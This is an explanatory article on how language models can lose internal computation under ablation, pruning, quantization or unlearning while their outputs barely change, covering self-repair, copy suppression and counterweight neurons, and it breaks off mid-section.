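# How a language model can be damaged inside while its outputs barely change

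## What does it mean for a model to be damaged inside while its outputs hold?

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Engineers and researchers often alter models after training. They remove parts to make a model smaller, store its numbers less precisely to make it cheaper to run, retrain it to drop unwanted knowledge, or switch off components to learn what each one does. They usually then check the model's answers, and if it scores about as well as before, they treat it as undamaged.

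"Internal damage" here means a loss or change in the computation inside a model, measured against the intact model, whatever happens to its outputs. Outputs are an unreliable guide to this damage, because a network can lose much of the computation behind an answer and still give the answer, or stop giving it while the computation stays in place. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (2026), a study of seven kinds of damage, found that models give little sign that they are damaged.

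### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that researchers still use for experiments, each vector has 768 numbers. The vector at each token position then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself. Layers read from it, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer deletes it.

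Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query, compares it with the earlier positions, and gives each of them a weight. The head "attends" to the positions with high weights, collects information from them, and writes the result into the stream at the current position. MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, also called feedforward layers) work on one position at a time. They pass its vector through a large set of neurons and add the output back to the vector.

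After the last layer, a final normalization rescales the vector to a standard size, and a matrix converts it into one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 1 to every logit leaves them unchanged. A model that decodes greedily outputs the token with the highest logit.

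Each part of the model only adds to the stream, so the logits are a sum with one term per part. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes out this sum. Researchers can therefore read a single head's output directly at the final layer and measure how much it raises the correct token's logit relative to that of a chosen wrong one. This is the head's direct contribution to the logit difference. The final normalization complicates the measurement because it divides by a quantity that depends on all the parts together, so removing one part slightly rescales the rest. Analysts usually hold that scale fixed. A part with almost no direct contribution can still matter a great deal by changing what later parts read.

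### The Mary and John task

Many experiments on internal damage use one small task because researchers know in unusual detail how a model performs it. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next token is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Across 100,000 such sentences, the correct name's logit was 3.56 higher than the other name's on average, and it was higher 99.3% of the time.

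Scores on IOI vary with the set-up. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, measured 94.8% on 300 sentences with the same model, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7%. A result therefore means little without the intact model's score from the same experiment.

Wang and colleagues traced the behavior to a circuit, a subset of the model's parts that is mainly responsible for one behavior. The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, grouped into seven classes. It finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains.

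Nine of the heads, in three of the classes, detect that "John" has already occurred. Four *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence and write it into the queries of later heads, which then attend less to "John". Three *name movers* attend to "Mary" and copy it, raising its logit. Two *negative name movers* lower the logit of the name they attend to. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) later explained this behavior in *Copy Suppression*. When earlier layers already predict a token that appears in the text, these heads attend to that token and lower its logit, which curbs naive copying. For one of the two, head 7 of layer 10 (written 10.7 or L10H7), this copy suppression accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary text.

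The last eight heads are *backup name movers*. They contribute little in the intact model but take over the copying when the regular name movers are removed. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. This was an early case of self-repair, in which other components change after a removal and restore part of the lost effect.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka measured the classes' direct contributions: +3.58 logits from the name movers, −2.09 from the negative name movers, +0.43 from the backups and +0.38 from the S-inhibition heads. The S-inhibition heads matter far more than their direct contribution suggests. When Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences where the two people had swapped roles, the logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model favored "John" about as strongly as it had favored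 "Mary".

### Five kinds of damage

*Ablation* replaces the output of a component while the model runs, to see what changes. The stored weights stay as they were. The replacement value matters more than one might expect:

- **Zero ablation** puts in zeros. Zero has no special meaning inside the network, and later layers may rely on a component's usual average output as a sort of constant, so zeroing can remove more than the information of interest. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy.
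- **Mean ablation** puts in the component's average over a reference set. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, which erases which name a head is passing on but keeps the fact that it is passing on a name.
- **Resample ablation** puts in the value the component took on another input, for instance a sentence about Gary, Nora and Naomi. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, generally recommend it, partly because it keeps the network closer to its normal range.

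*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed that a circuit's faithfulness score can depend heavily on how the circuit is tested. In the original test, the IOI circuit on its own recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Under one reasonable variation of the method, the median recovery was well above 100%.

*Pruning* and *quantization* change the stored model to save memory or computation. *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes unstructured pruning, which deletes individual weights anywhere in the model, from structured pruning, which deletes whole units of the architecture, such as neurons or attention heads. Quantization stores numbers with fewer bits, typically by rounding 16-bit floating-point numbers to 8-bit integers (*NIRVANA*, 2025). Some methods round only the weights,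 while others also round the activations (the values computed while the model runs). Structured pruning therefore removes some parts of the model entirely, whereas quantization usually changes a very large number of values slightly.

*Random noise* disturbs weights or activations without targeting any particular function, and its effect depends heavily on its strength. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, in one well-known experiment on factual recall, the model could recover the correct answer when the noise was only slightly weaker than the original level.

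In *unlearning*, unlike the other cases, the loss is intentional. Developers change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data. The standard is a model retrained from scratch without those data. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the unlearned model as an approximation of this retrained model, but concludes that the two cannot be compared directly for large language models. Evaluators therefore use other evidence, often the model's answers.

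### Scores that come from the output

An output-level metric uses only what the model outputs. The most familiar is accuracy, the share of test items the model answers correctly. Accuracy counts each item only as right or wrong, so it can stay the same despite large internal damage until the damage is enough to change answers. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that such all-or-nothing scores can make an important component look irrelevant.

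*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) includes an example in which accuracy alone gave almost no warning that a model would collapse under heavier corruption. The experimenters overwrote eight rows of a single MLP matrix in a model with 27 billion parameters and had it answer each of 24 easy problems four times. The intact model got 69.8% right. With corruption at 20 times the normal spread of the matrix's entries, it got 70.8%, a gain of one answer in 96. At 60 times the score was 66.7%, and at 200 times it was zero.

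Accuracy measures only the share of questions a model answers correctly, so new correct answers can offset new errors. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that most of the quantized models it tested had accuracy within 1% of the original model's, although many individual answers had changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts running text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model assigns to each actual next token, so a perplexity of 10 corresponds to a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Perplexity changes smoothly, but because it averages over all the tokens in the text, losing an ability that matters for only a few of them barely affects it.

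KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) compares the two models' whole probability distributions. With P for the intact model and Q for the damaged one, it is the sum over all tokens of P × ln(P/Q), measured in nats. It is zero only if the distributions are identical. Swapping P and Q gives a different number; *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) computes it from the original to the quantized model, the direction used below. The same paper found that, for one nearly lossless 8-bit model, the standard function in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, returned impossible negative values on 30.2% of tokens and underestimated the average by 19%. The function was least reliable for the models closest to the original, which are the ones being checked for small hidden changes.

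### A worked example

Suppose the intact model puts "Mary" 3 logits ahead of "John", and these are the only two candidates. Softmax gives "Mary" a probability of e³/(e³ + 1), or 0.95. If damage cuts the lead to 1 logit, the probability falls to 0.73. The KL divergence is 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.73) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.27), or about 0.17 nats.

The damage has removed two thirds of the margin, but the greedy answer is still "Mary". On a test of such sentences, accuracy would be 100% before and after the damage. If the original lead had been 1.5 logits, the same damage would have flipped the answer. So the drop in accuracy depends on both the size of the damage and how many items the model was already close to getting wrong.

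Now suppose that other components respond to the damage and restore 1.5 logits. The lead is then 2.5, the probability is 0.92, and the KL divergence is below 0.01 nats. Even the logit difference, which picks up partial effects that accuracy misses, has dropped by only 0.5 logits, though the damaged part lost 2.

Real models behave this way. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ran the IOI task on Pythia-410M, an open model, and rounded the weights of ten heads to 4 bits. These heads retrieve the answer name. Their direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the logit difference at the output fell by only 0.54. The rounding was deliberately crude, so the figures illustrate the compensation but don't indicate what a well-tuned quantizer would do.

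### Four combinations

Comparing the inside of a model with its output gives four cases.

| | Output unchanged | Output changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Computation intact** | The model is sound | Output gone with structure intact |
| **Computation lost or altered** | Structure gone with output intact | The model is visibly broken |

Output scores correctly identify the sound model and the visibly broken one, but they mislead in the other two cases. When a model has lost internal structure but its output holds, a good score gives false reassurance. For example, a compressed model passes its benchmarks, or a researcher ablates a component, sees no effect and wrongly concludes that the model never used it. The opposite error occurs when a model stops producing an output but keeps the structure behind it, because people can take the bad score as proof that something has been removed. Unlearning is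 the main example. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning", points out that many benchmarks reward a model for not disclosing the forgotten material, which developers can achieve without removing the influence of the data.

Placing a model in the table requires a way to tell whether its structure has survived, and the obvious checks are poor. Changes in its weights or activations do not prove damage. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior. Internal measurements such as CKA (a similarity score between models), linear probes and sparse autoencoder features have to account for this in different ways.

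A circuit can also fail while all its parts are still in place. Faumi and Sumanathilaka pruned 30% of the MLP neurons in GPT-2 small, chosen by weight size, and left all 26 heads of the IOI circuit untouched. The name movers still copied names, but the altered residual stream now steered two of the main ones toward "John". The direct contribution of the name movers as a group fell from +3.58 to −1.10 logits, and the model ranked the correct name higher in only 17.7% of sentences.

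## How do later parts of the network make up for a removed part?

Self-repair after an ablation takes several forms. Some later components raise the correct token's logit more than before, while others that had been lowering it now lower it less. The final normalization can also enlarge the remaining signal.

### The name mover knockout

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair while checking their map of the IOI circuit. Most classes in the circuit contain several heads that do the same work, so they wanted to know whether they had missed any name movers. They removed the three known ones at once by mean ablation, and the logit difference, which measures the model's lead for the correct name, fell by only 5%, from 3.56 to about 3.4. These heads directly contribute about as much as the entire lead, so the lead should have nearly disappeared if everything else had stayed the same.

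Wang and colleagues used path patching to compare each head's direct effect on the final logits before and after the knockout. This method runs the model on one sentence, replaces a single head's output with its value from another sentence, and lets the replacement reach only a chosen destination, in this case the logits. After the knockout, heads that had contributed little became the main contributors. One of the two negative name movers, head 10.7, now raised the correct name's logit, and the other lowered it less than before.

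The paper classifies eight heads as backup name movers. These heads belonged to no other class, and their direct effect after the knockout exceeded 2%, a cut-off the paper describes as arbitrary. Four behave much like ordinary name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two attend mainly to the repeated name. The label "backup" therefore describes how the heads' contributions changed after the knockout, and the eight may not share a mechanism.

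In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the knockout with a different set-up, and the logit difference fell by 0.28 from 2.57, or 11%. They then removed the name movers and the backups together, which did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Testing these heads separately and adding up the results therefore underestimates how much the model depends on them.

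### Whole layers and factual questions

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behavior in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, which suggests that the knockout result isn't peculiar to a model as small as GPT-2 small or a task as narrow as IOI. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played professionally (baseball). They ablated one whole attention or MLP layer at a time, at the last token position, by replacing its output with outputs from 15 other prompts.

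They measured each layer's importance in two ways, both based on the logit of the model's most likely next token:

- The **direct effect** is the layer's direct contribution to that logit.
- The **total effect** is the change in the logit when the experimenters ablate the layer and let all later layers respond.

The total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers, and outside the late layers the two measures correlated only weakly. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, because ablation removes what the layer adds to the logit and may also disrupt later layers that need the layer's output.

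McGrath and colleagues then measured the direct effect of every later layer again with the ablation in place. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster in Greek myth that grew new heads to replace severed ones. In the intact model, many late MLP layers lower the logit of the leading token, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure. When the ablated attention layer no longer raised that logit, these MLP layers lowered it less.

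Both responses can hide a removal, but they mean different things. McGrath and colleagues show this with a toy model in which the output is the sum of an early part, x, and a later part, f. Suppose x is normally 2 and the experimenter sets it to 0:

| Behavior of the later part | Intact output | Output after removing x |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure: f is always −x | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Backup: f is 0 if x is 2, and 2 otherwise | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 |

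In both rows, the removal has no effect on the output. With erasure, the early part's signal didn't reach the output even before the removal, whereas with a backup it did, and the later part replaces it once it is gone. Real layers do some of both, and neither mechanism cancels the loss completely.

McGrath and colleagues measured the overall response by adding up the changes in direct effect across all later layers. The response was strongest when a middle layer was ablated, restoring about 70% of the lost logit. The relationship between the ablated layer's direct effect and the later compensation was closest to linear at layer 23 of 32, where a straight line explained 92% of the variance. Almost all of the compensation for that layer came from MLP layers that lowered the logit less than usual, so the comparison to a hydra growing new heads fits poorly. Attention layers played a larger part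 when the ablated layer was earlier. Ablating the first layers had large total effects but produced no such compensation, because those layers had almost no direct effect to restore.

Self-repair can arise without dropout, a training technique that sets random values inside the network to zero at each step so that the network learns to work with parts missing. Wang and colleagues had suggested that dropout causes self-repair, but DeepMind trained this Chinchilla model without any form of it. Dropout may still strengthen the effect in models trained with it. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training itself may sometimes break components and so favor networks that can cope, but they call this conjecture.

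### Measuring the repair of a single head

Removing a whole layer is drastic, and factual prompts are a special kind of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore tested individual heads on ordinary text. Their main example is Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, which they ran on a million tokens of the Pile, the dataset its developers trained it on. They also tested other Pythia models, GPT-2 models and Llama-7B. They used resample ablation and defined the repair on each token as

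self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct contribution

The direct contribution here is to the logit of the correct next token alone, and not to a difference between two tokens.

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. After resample ablation it usually adds close to nothing, so its direct contribution changes by −0.5. If nothing else responded, the logit would also fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3 logits. If it falls by 0.7, the self-repair is −0.2. Rushing and Nanda call this second case downstream breakage, because later components now work worse.

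Most heads make a large direct contribution on only a small share of tokens. To avoid measuring noise, Rushing and Nanda focused on the 2% of tokens where each head contributed most. They found repair for many heads in the later layers, in every model family they tested. On average, the repair was incomplete, so the correct token still lost some of its logit.

The definition covers only what a head adds to the logits directly. Many heads, such as the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit, matter mainly because later components use their output. These measurements don't show whether other components make up for the loss of these indirect effects.

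### Suppression that falls away

Some of the repair comes from heads that perform copy suppression. McDougall and colleagues give the example "All's fair in love and". Earlier layers predict "love" again, and head 10.7 attends back to "love" in the prompt and lowers that token's logit, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

Head 10.7's attention depends on what earlier components predict. If an experimenter removes the components that predict "love", the head attends less to that word and subtracts less from its logit. The logit therefore falls by less than the removed components added. Rushing and Nanda's definition counts this as self-repair, even though no other component has taken over the role of the removed ones.

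The same thing happens in the IOI task, where the name movers raise the prediction of "Mary" and the negative name movers lower it. McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers and recorded how much each later head's direct contribution rose. The two negative name movers accounted for 39% of the total rise.

When the name movers copy a name, negative heads attend to it more and backup heads attend to it less. Removing the name movers reverses both patterns. The negative heads then attend less to "Mary", the correct name, and lower its score less, while the backup heads attend to it more and raise its score more.

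It is less clear what the backup heads respond to. McDougall and colleagues edited the name movers' output as the later heads received it, removing only the direction in the residual stream that the final matrix converts into the logit for "Mary". The contributions of most backup heads hardly changed, so something else in the output must control them, but the study did not identify it. The negative heads also depended partly on this unidentified signal, so copy suppression in its simplest form does not fully explain their behavior.

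One suppressing head can also make up for the loss of another. When McDougall and colleagues removed head 10.7, the second negative head often suppressed more, because the prediction now reached it at full strength. They found similar heads in GPT-2 medium. They also found copy suppression in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, but it was weaker.

### Neurons that erase less

Rushing and Nanda traced the erasure in MLP layers to individual neurons. Suppose a head adds 1 logit to a token and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net gain of 0.3. If the experimenter removes the head, the neuron stops subtracting, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1 and the self-repair is 0.7. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. It requires the head to cause the neuron's response. If an earlier component drove both the head and the neuron, removing the head would leave the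 neuron's subtraction in place.

A few neurons often account for much of the compensation. The final MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, but when Rushing and Nanda ablated one head just before it, the single most helpful neuron restored 10% of the head's direct contribution in over 40% of cases. Many other neurons also shifted slightly, but in both directions, so their changes largely canceled out.

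The most helpful neurons also differ from one text to the next. In a test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens. An experimenter therefore can't expect to get clean ablation results on new text by holding the same few repairing neurons fixed.

### Repair through normalization

Rushing and Nanda also found repair where no later attention head or MLP could respond. In Pythia models, each layer's attention heads and MLP process the same input in parallel. The last layer's heads therefore feed only into the final normalization, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Even so, ablating some of these heads lowered the correct logit by less than the heads had been contributing to it.

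The reason is that removing a head usually shortens the stream. Components that favor the same token tend to write in similar directions, and the output that replaces the head's rarely points the same way. A shorter stream means a smaller divisor, which enlarges everything that remains. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, then for a head in the last layer

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct contribution

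If the correct token has a logit of 10, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and ablating that head makes S/S′ equal to 1.02, then the first term is 0.02 × 10, or +0.20, and the second is 1.02 × −0.5, or −0.51. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so the 2% change in scale makes up for 0.19 of the loss. The same change also multiplies competing tokens' logits by 1.02, so it increases the correct token's lead over a competitor by only 2%.

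How often the normalization divisor shrinks depends on the type of ablation. On the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M contributed most, the divisor shrank 91% of the time under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zeroing another head in the same model sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though that head had been adding to it. Rushing and Nanda therefore advise experimenters to avoid zero ablation or to freeze the divisor.

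They estimate that normalization explains up to about 30% of self-repair on average, but the figure is rough. They calculated it as a share of each head's direct contribution, using only the 2% of tokens where that contribution was largest. They also counted shares below 0% as 0% and shares above 100% as 100%. Without these limits, the averages were too extreme to interpret. They treat the figure as evidence that the effect is real and not trivial.

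Normalization explains much less in other set-ups. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu studied small units, mostly single neurons, in models that judged statements true or false (*Every Ablation Is a Dose*, 2026). Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked. Instead of deleting the units, they swapped in values from the opposite kind of statement. A swap need not shorten the stream the way a deletion does, so their figure doesn't contradict the earlier estimate.

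### Why the repair is uneven

The amount of repair varies widely from token to token, which the averages don't show. Rushing and Nanda plotted the results of ablating single heads in Pythia-410M on 5,000 individual tokens. For the same head, later parts could make up for almost none of the loss on one token and far more than all of it on another, where the model did better without the head. For one head that often made a large direct contribution, the size of that contribution had no clear relation to how much the logit changed after ablation.

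The way these mechanisms work makes uneven compensation likely. Copy suppression matters only when the model is about to repeat a token from the text. The normalization effect grows with the size of the token's logit, and the neurons that help compensate change with the content. An experimenter therefore can't recover a component's true importance by adding a fixed percentage to an ablation result.

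A few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so a test may still identify them even if incomplete repair makes it underestimate every head's importance by half. The risk of missing a head that matters is greater for heads of middling importance, and for narrow tasks like IOI, where the repair can be nearly complete.

Rushing and Nanda tentatively explain this behavior with what they call the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, a model builds its prediction gradually, and several heads in different layers can do the same job. The earliest of them normally does it, and its output signals to the later ones that the job is done. If an experimenter removes that head, the cue for the job is still in the stream, and a later head responds to it.

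The backup name movers fit this account. They copy names in ordinary text, and start doing so in the IOI task when experimenters feed them the residual stream that the regular name movers read. Some heads also contribute less when experimenters add the heads' own output to their input, as if the job were already done. But Rushing and Nanda acknowledge evidence against the hypothesis. They saw no sign of repair for induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, or for the heads that track the previous token. Some circuits also contain heads whose specialized work later layers could not easily redo, such as the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit.

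If the hypothesis is right, self-repair is a by-product of how the model normally predicts text. Repair through normalization certainly is, because it follows from the arithmetic. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that self-repair was more than a by-product, but this finding made them more cautious. They also warn that some apparent repair may occur because ablation can put a model into an internal state that no real input would produce.

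### What later work changed

The early studies used different models, tasks and measures, so their percentages can't simply be added together. Gupta and colleagues (2026) instead divided the repair in a single experiment into parts that add up. If D is the direct contribution that the damaged heads lose and H is the drop in the logit difference at the output, then

D − H = R + B + N

Ablating the ten most important name-retrieving heads in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, led to a repair of 0.97 logits. The net change in all other heads and MLP layers supplied 0.51 of this, and the reduction in copy suppression supplied 0.32. That leaves about 0.14, or 14% of the repair, for the effect of the final normalization.

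The suppressing heads took only 0.41 logits off the correct name in the intact model, so turning off could restore no more than that. With twenty or more heads ablated, B was at least twice as large as R. But B is a net figure, and large changes in opposite directions can cancel within it. The balance between these parts also varies with model size.

In another test, on Pythia-410M, Gupta and colleagues hid the damaged heads' output from selected later heads but let every other component receive it as usual. The backup heads among those selected did not contribute more, although they had after a full ablation. Whatever triggers the backup heads therefore seems to reach them through other components, which may help explain why McDougall and colleagues could not find it in the "Mary" direction of the name movers' output.

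Gong and colleagues tested whether the backups in GPT-2 small respond to the loss of the name movers in particular or to any damage of similar size. Removing other sets of three heads hurt the model about as much but did not trigger the same backups. When they froze the normalization scale, the backups stood out more clearly, so rescaling does not explain them.

The term "repair" is now disputed. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the apparent reaction to damage is mostly a fixed coupling between components that already operates in the intact model.

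## Is this repair, or a balance that was there before the damage?

A later component that contributes more after an ablation may be a backup that has switched on, which would mean the model has spare capacity. Or it may have been opposing the removed component all along, and now has less to oppose. In that case, the opposing signals were already balanced in the intact model, and the ablation upset that balance.

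An ordinary ablation can't separate these readings, because it gives only two measurements: one with the component in place and one without it. Suppose an early component normally adds 2 logits to the correct answer, and consider three ways a later component might respond:

| Later component | Early part adds 2 | Early part adds 1 | Early part adds 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposes in proportion | −2 | −1 | 0 |
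| Takes over gradually | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| Switches on at a threshold | 0 | 0 | +2 |

In every row, removing the early part raises the later part's contribution by 2 logits. Only the middle column shows whether the later part takes over gradually or all at once, so an experimenter has to weaken the signal in steps.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues did this in four instruction-tuned models, versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models judged whether short factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. For each model, they kept only the pairs it judged correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs. Their score, the verdict margin, is the average logit of the words for the correct verdict minus that of the words for the wrong one.

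In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which the paper calls the core, accounted for more than half of this margin. Llama's core is a single neuron. When the experimenters replaced its activation with the one it has on the partner statement, the combined margin for true and false statements fell from 7.78 to 3.67 logits.

The core's activations on the two partner statements define a scale. A dose of +1 is its normal activation on the current statement, −1 is its activation on the partner, and 0 is the midpoint, where it carries no information about which statement is true. If a is the normal activation, a′ the activation on the partner and m the midpoint, then setting the core to any value v gives

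dose = 2 × (m − v) / (a′ − a)

Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, so m is 3. On the true statement, zero ablation gives a dose of 2 × (3 − 0) / (1 − 5), or −1.5. Zeroing the neuron therefore reverses its signal instead of removing it, and by more than using its activation from the partner statement would. On the false statement, zeroing it gives a dose of +1.5, which makes the signal stronger than normal.

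Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average if the reference set is balanced. But the dose on a single pair can be large when the two activations are close together, and its magnitude reached 5.1 in these models. Resampling from the same task gives a dose near +1 or −1, depending on which kind of statement supplies the new value. With all three methods, the experimenter does not choose the dose, because it depends on the data.

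### Counterweights and relays

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each of 81 later units contributed at each dose. Most of these units are single MLP neurons, and the rest are single directions in the output of an attention head or MLP layer. The experimenters replaced each unit's activation with its value from the partner statement, holding the core at the same dose in both runs, and recorded how much of the verdict margin disappeared. A positive contribution supports the correct verdict and a negative one works against it. This measure includes effects that pass through later layers, which a direct contribution excludes.

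Within the range from −1 to +1, most units roughly followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γ × dose

Here "own" is what the unit contributes when the core is neutral, and γ (gamma) is how strongly the unit responds to the core's signal. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative γ a counterweight and a unit with a positive γ a relay.

One neuron in layer 27 of the Qwen model has an own value of −1.79 and a γ of −1.16. In the intact model, where the dose is 1, the line gives −1.79 − 1.16, or −2.95 logits, close to the measured −2.87. If the experimenter removes the core's signal, the dose is 0 and the line gives −1.79. The neuron's contribution has risen by 1.16 logits, which anyone comparing only these two states would record as repair. But its contribution still counts against the correct verdict, and the same own value and γ describe the neuron before and after the removal,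 so nothing new has switched on.

At a dose of −1, the line gives −0.63 and the measured value is about −0.5. When the experimenters pushed the core further, it came to signal the wrong verdict, and the neuron began to support the correct one. This fits a unit that opposes whatever the core signals.

A counterweight can also look like an idle backup. A neuron in layer 24 of the Mistral model has an own value of +0.095 and a γ of −0.093. These nearly cancel in the intact model, where the neuron contributes about 0.002 logits, but at dose 0 it contributes 0.095. It behaves like the gradual takeover in the table above. So a component can contribute almost nothing in the intact model and still supply part of a missing signal without having a switch. The straight line is evidence against a threshold, but it doesn't rule out backups.

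### How well the line fits

Of the 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Among the other 13 units, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical cut-off.

The experimenters fitted each line to doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested it at +½ and −½ without refitting. The R² on these doses ranged from 0.65 for Mistral to 0.91 for Llama, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average. A unit that stayed flat and then jumped would have fitted badly.

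The test doesn't establish that the response is exactly straight. Joining the neighboring measurements predicted the responses at the half doses, which lie between the fitted ones, with about a quarter of the line's squared error. A curve with a quadratic term did even better, although it barely changed the slopes. The results are also averages over hundreds of statements, so they could look smooth even if a unit switched on at a different dose for each statement. Beyond a dose of −1, most responses level off, so the line describes only activations that occur naturally.

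The choice of units also limits the result. Ahmad and colleagues picked units whose output strongly promotes or suppresses words such as "true", "fake" or "wrong". They chose them from the weights alone, before running any doses, so they did not select units by how they responded to the doses. But the ratio of 52 to 16 applies only to units whose outputs are readable in this way, and the main experiments cover one task with a one-word answer.

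The weights provide the best evidence that the couplings predate the ablation. For each unit, Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction in which the core writes to the residual stream with the directions the unit reads. More closely aligned units tended to have larger slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. However, alignment doesn't distinguish counterweights from relays, and it correlates about as strongly with a unit's contribution in the intact model as with its slope. The main units responded similarly in the pretrained versions of all four models, so instruction tuning did not create the effect.

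The experimenters also tested a circuit in GPT-2 small that other researchers had mapped, which performs the indirect object identification (IOI) task. They took a pair of name movers in layer 9 as the core and varied its output by graded amounts, using 300 pairs of sentences with the two names swapped. Ten of the circuit's heads are in later layers, where the change can reach them. Seven of the ten responded linearly, and all seven were counterweights, meaning they opposed the change: five backup name movers, the remaining name mover, and head 10.7, which performs copy suppression. Head 10.7 had a slope of −0.89, about seven times the next largest in magnitude.

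Two of the other three heads hardly responded. The third, which was the second negative name mover, had a curved response because it received the core's signal largely through head 10.7. When the experimenters dosed head 10.7 along with the core, the curve became nearly straight.

These results depend somewhat on the analysis. If the fit leaves out the intact measurement, two of the seven heads no longer have a reliable slope, and a head in layer 8 gains one even though it runs before the core and can't be affected by it. Choosing the reference values another way gives all ten later heads a reliable slope, but the lines then predict new doses less well.

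### Why the figures for normalization differ

Rushing and Nanda's estimate of up to about 30% is a share of the removed head's direct contribution. Ahmad and colleagues' limit of 4.5% is a share of the change in a later neuron's contribution. They checked one such neuron in each of three models. The 4.5% comes from a dose far outside the natural range, and within that range the largest share was 0.6%.

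Deleting a head usually shortens the residual stream, whereas an extreme dose can lengthen it by replacing a signal with a larger one. At the largest dose, normalization shrank the remaining signals by 11% on true statements in Qwen.

Rescaling also can't produce the pattern that counterweights show, because it multiplies every contribution by the same positive number and so can't turn a negative contribution into a positive one. For example, enlarging a contribution of −2.87 by 2% makes it −2.93, which is further from zero. Normalization is a poor explanation for the counterweights, but it can still restore a good part of the logit after a deletion. Ahmad and colleagues recommend holding the normalization scale fixed in deletion experiments.

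### The case for switching on

Gong and colleagues describe the backup name movers as dormant components that become active when the regular name movers are lost. When they removed the three name movers, the backups' combined direct contribution rose from +0.57 to +1.68 logits, increasing with each removal. When they held the backups at their outputs from the intact model after the removal, the model lost another 0.57 logits of its lead for the correct name, so the extra contribution does help to preserve the answer.

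Both readings predict these results. A counterweight would also respond more as more of the signal disappeared, and holding it at its intact output would also cancel the benefit. The backups were also already contributing 0.57 logits in the intact model.

Gong and colleagues also prove that measuring each component separately in the intact model can fail to distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Their proof uses a constructed example, so it shows that such backups could go unnoticed, but not that GPT-2 contains any. Ahmad and colleagues likewise accept that their results don't rule out a component that is unresponsive in the intact model and activates only after an ablation.

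### Why training would produce opposing parts

McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout, even though such training does not directly reward backup components. Opposing components are easier to explain than backups, because they can improve predictions in an undamaged model.

McDougall and colleagues suggest three reasons why heads that lower a likely token might form, and call all three speculative:

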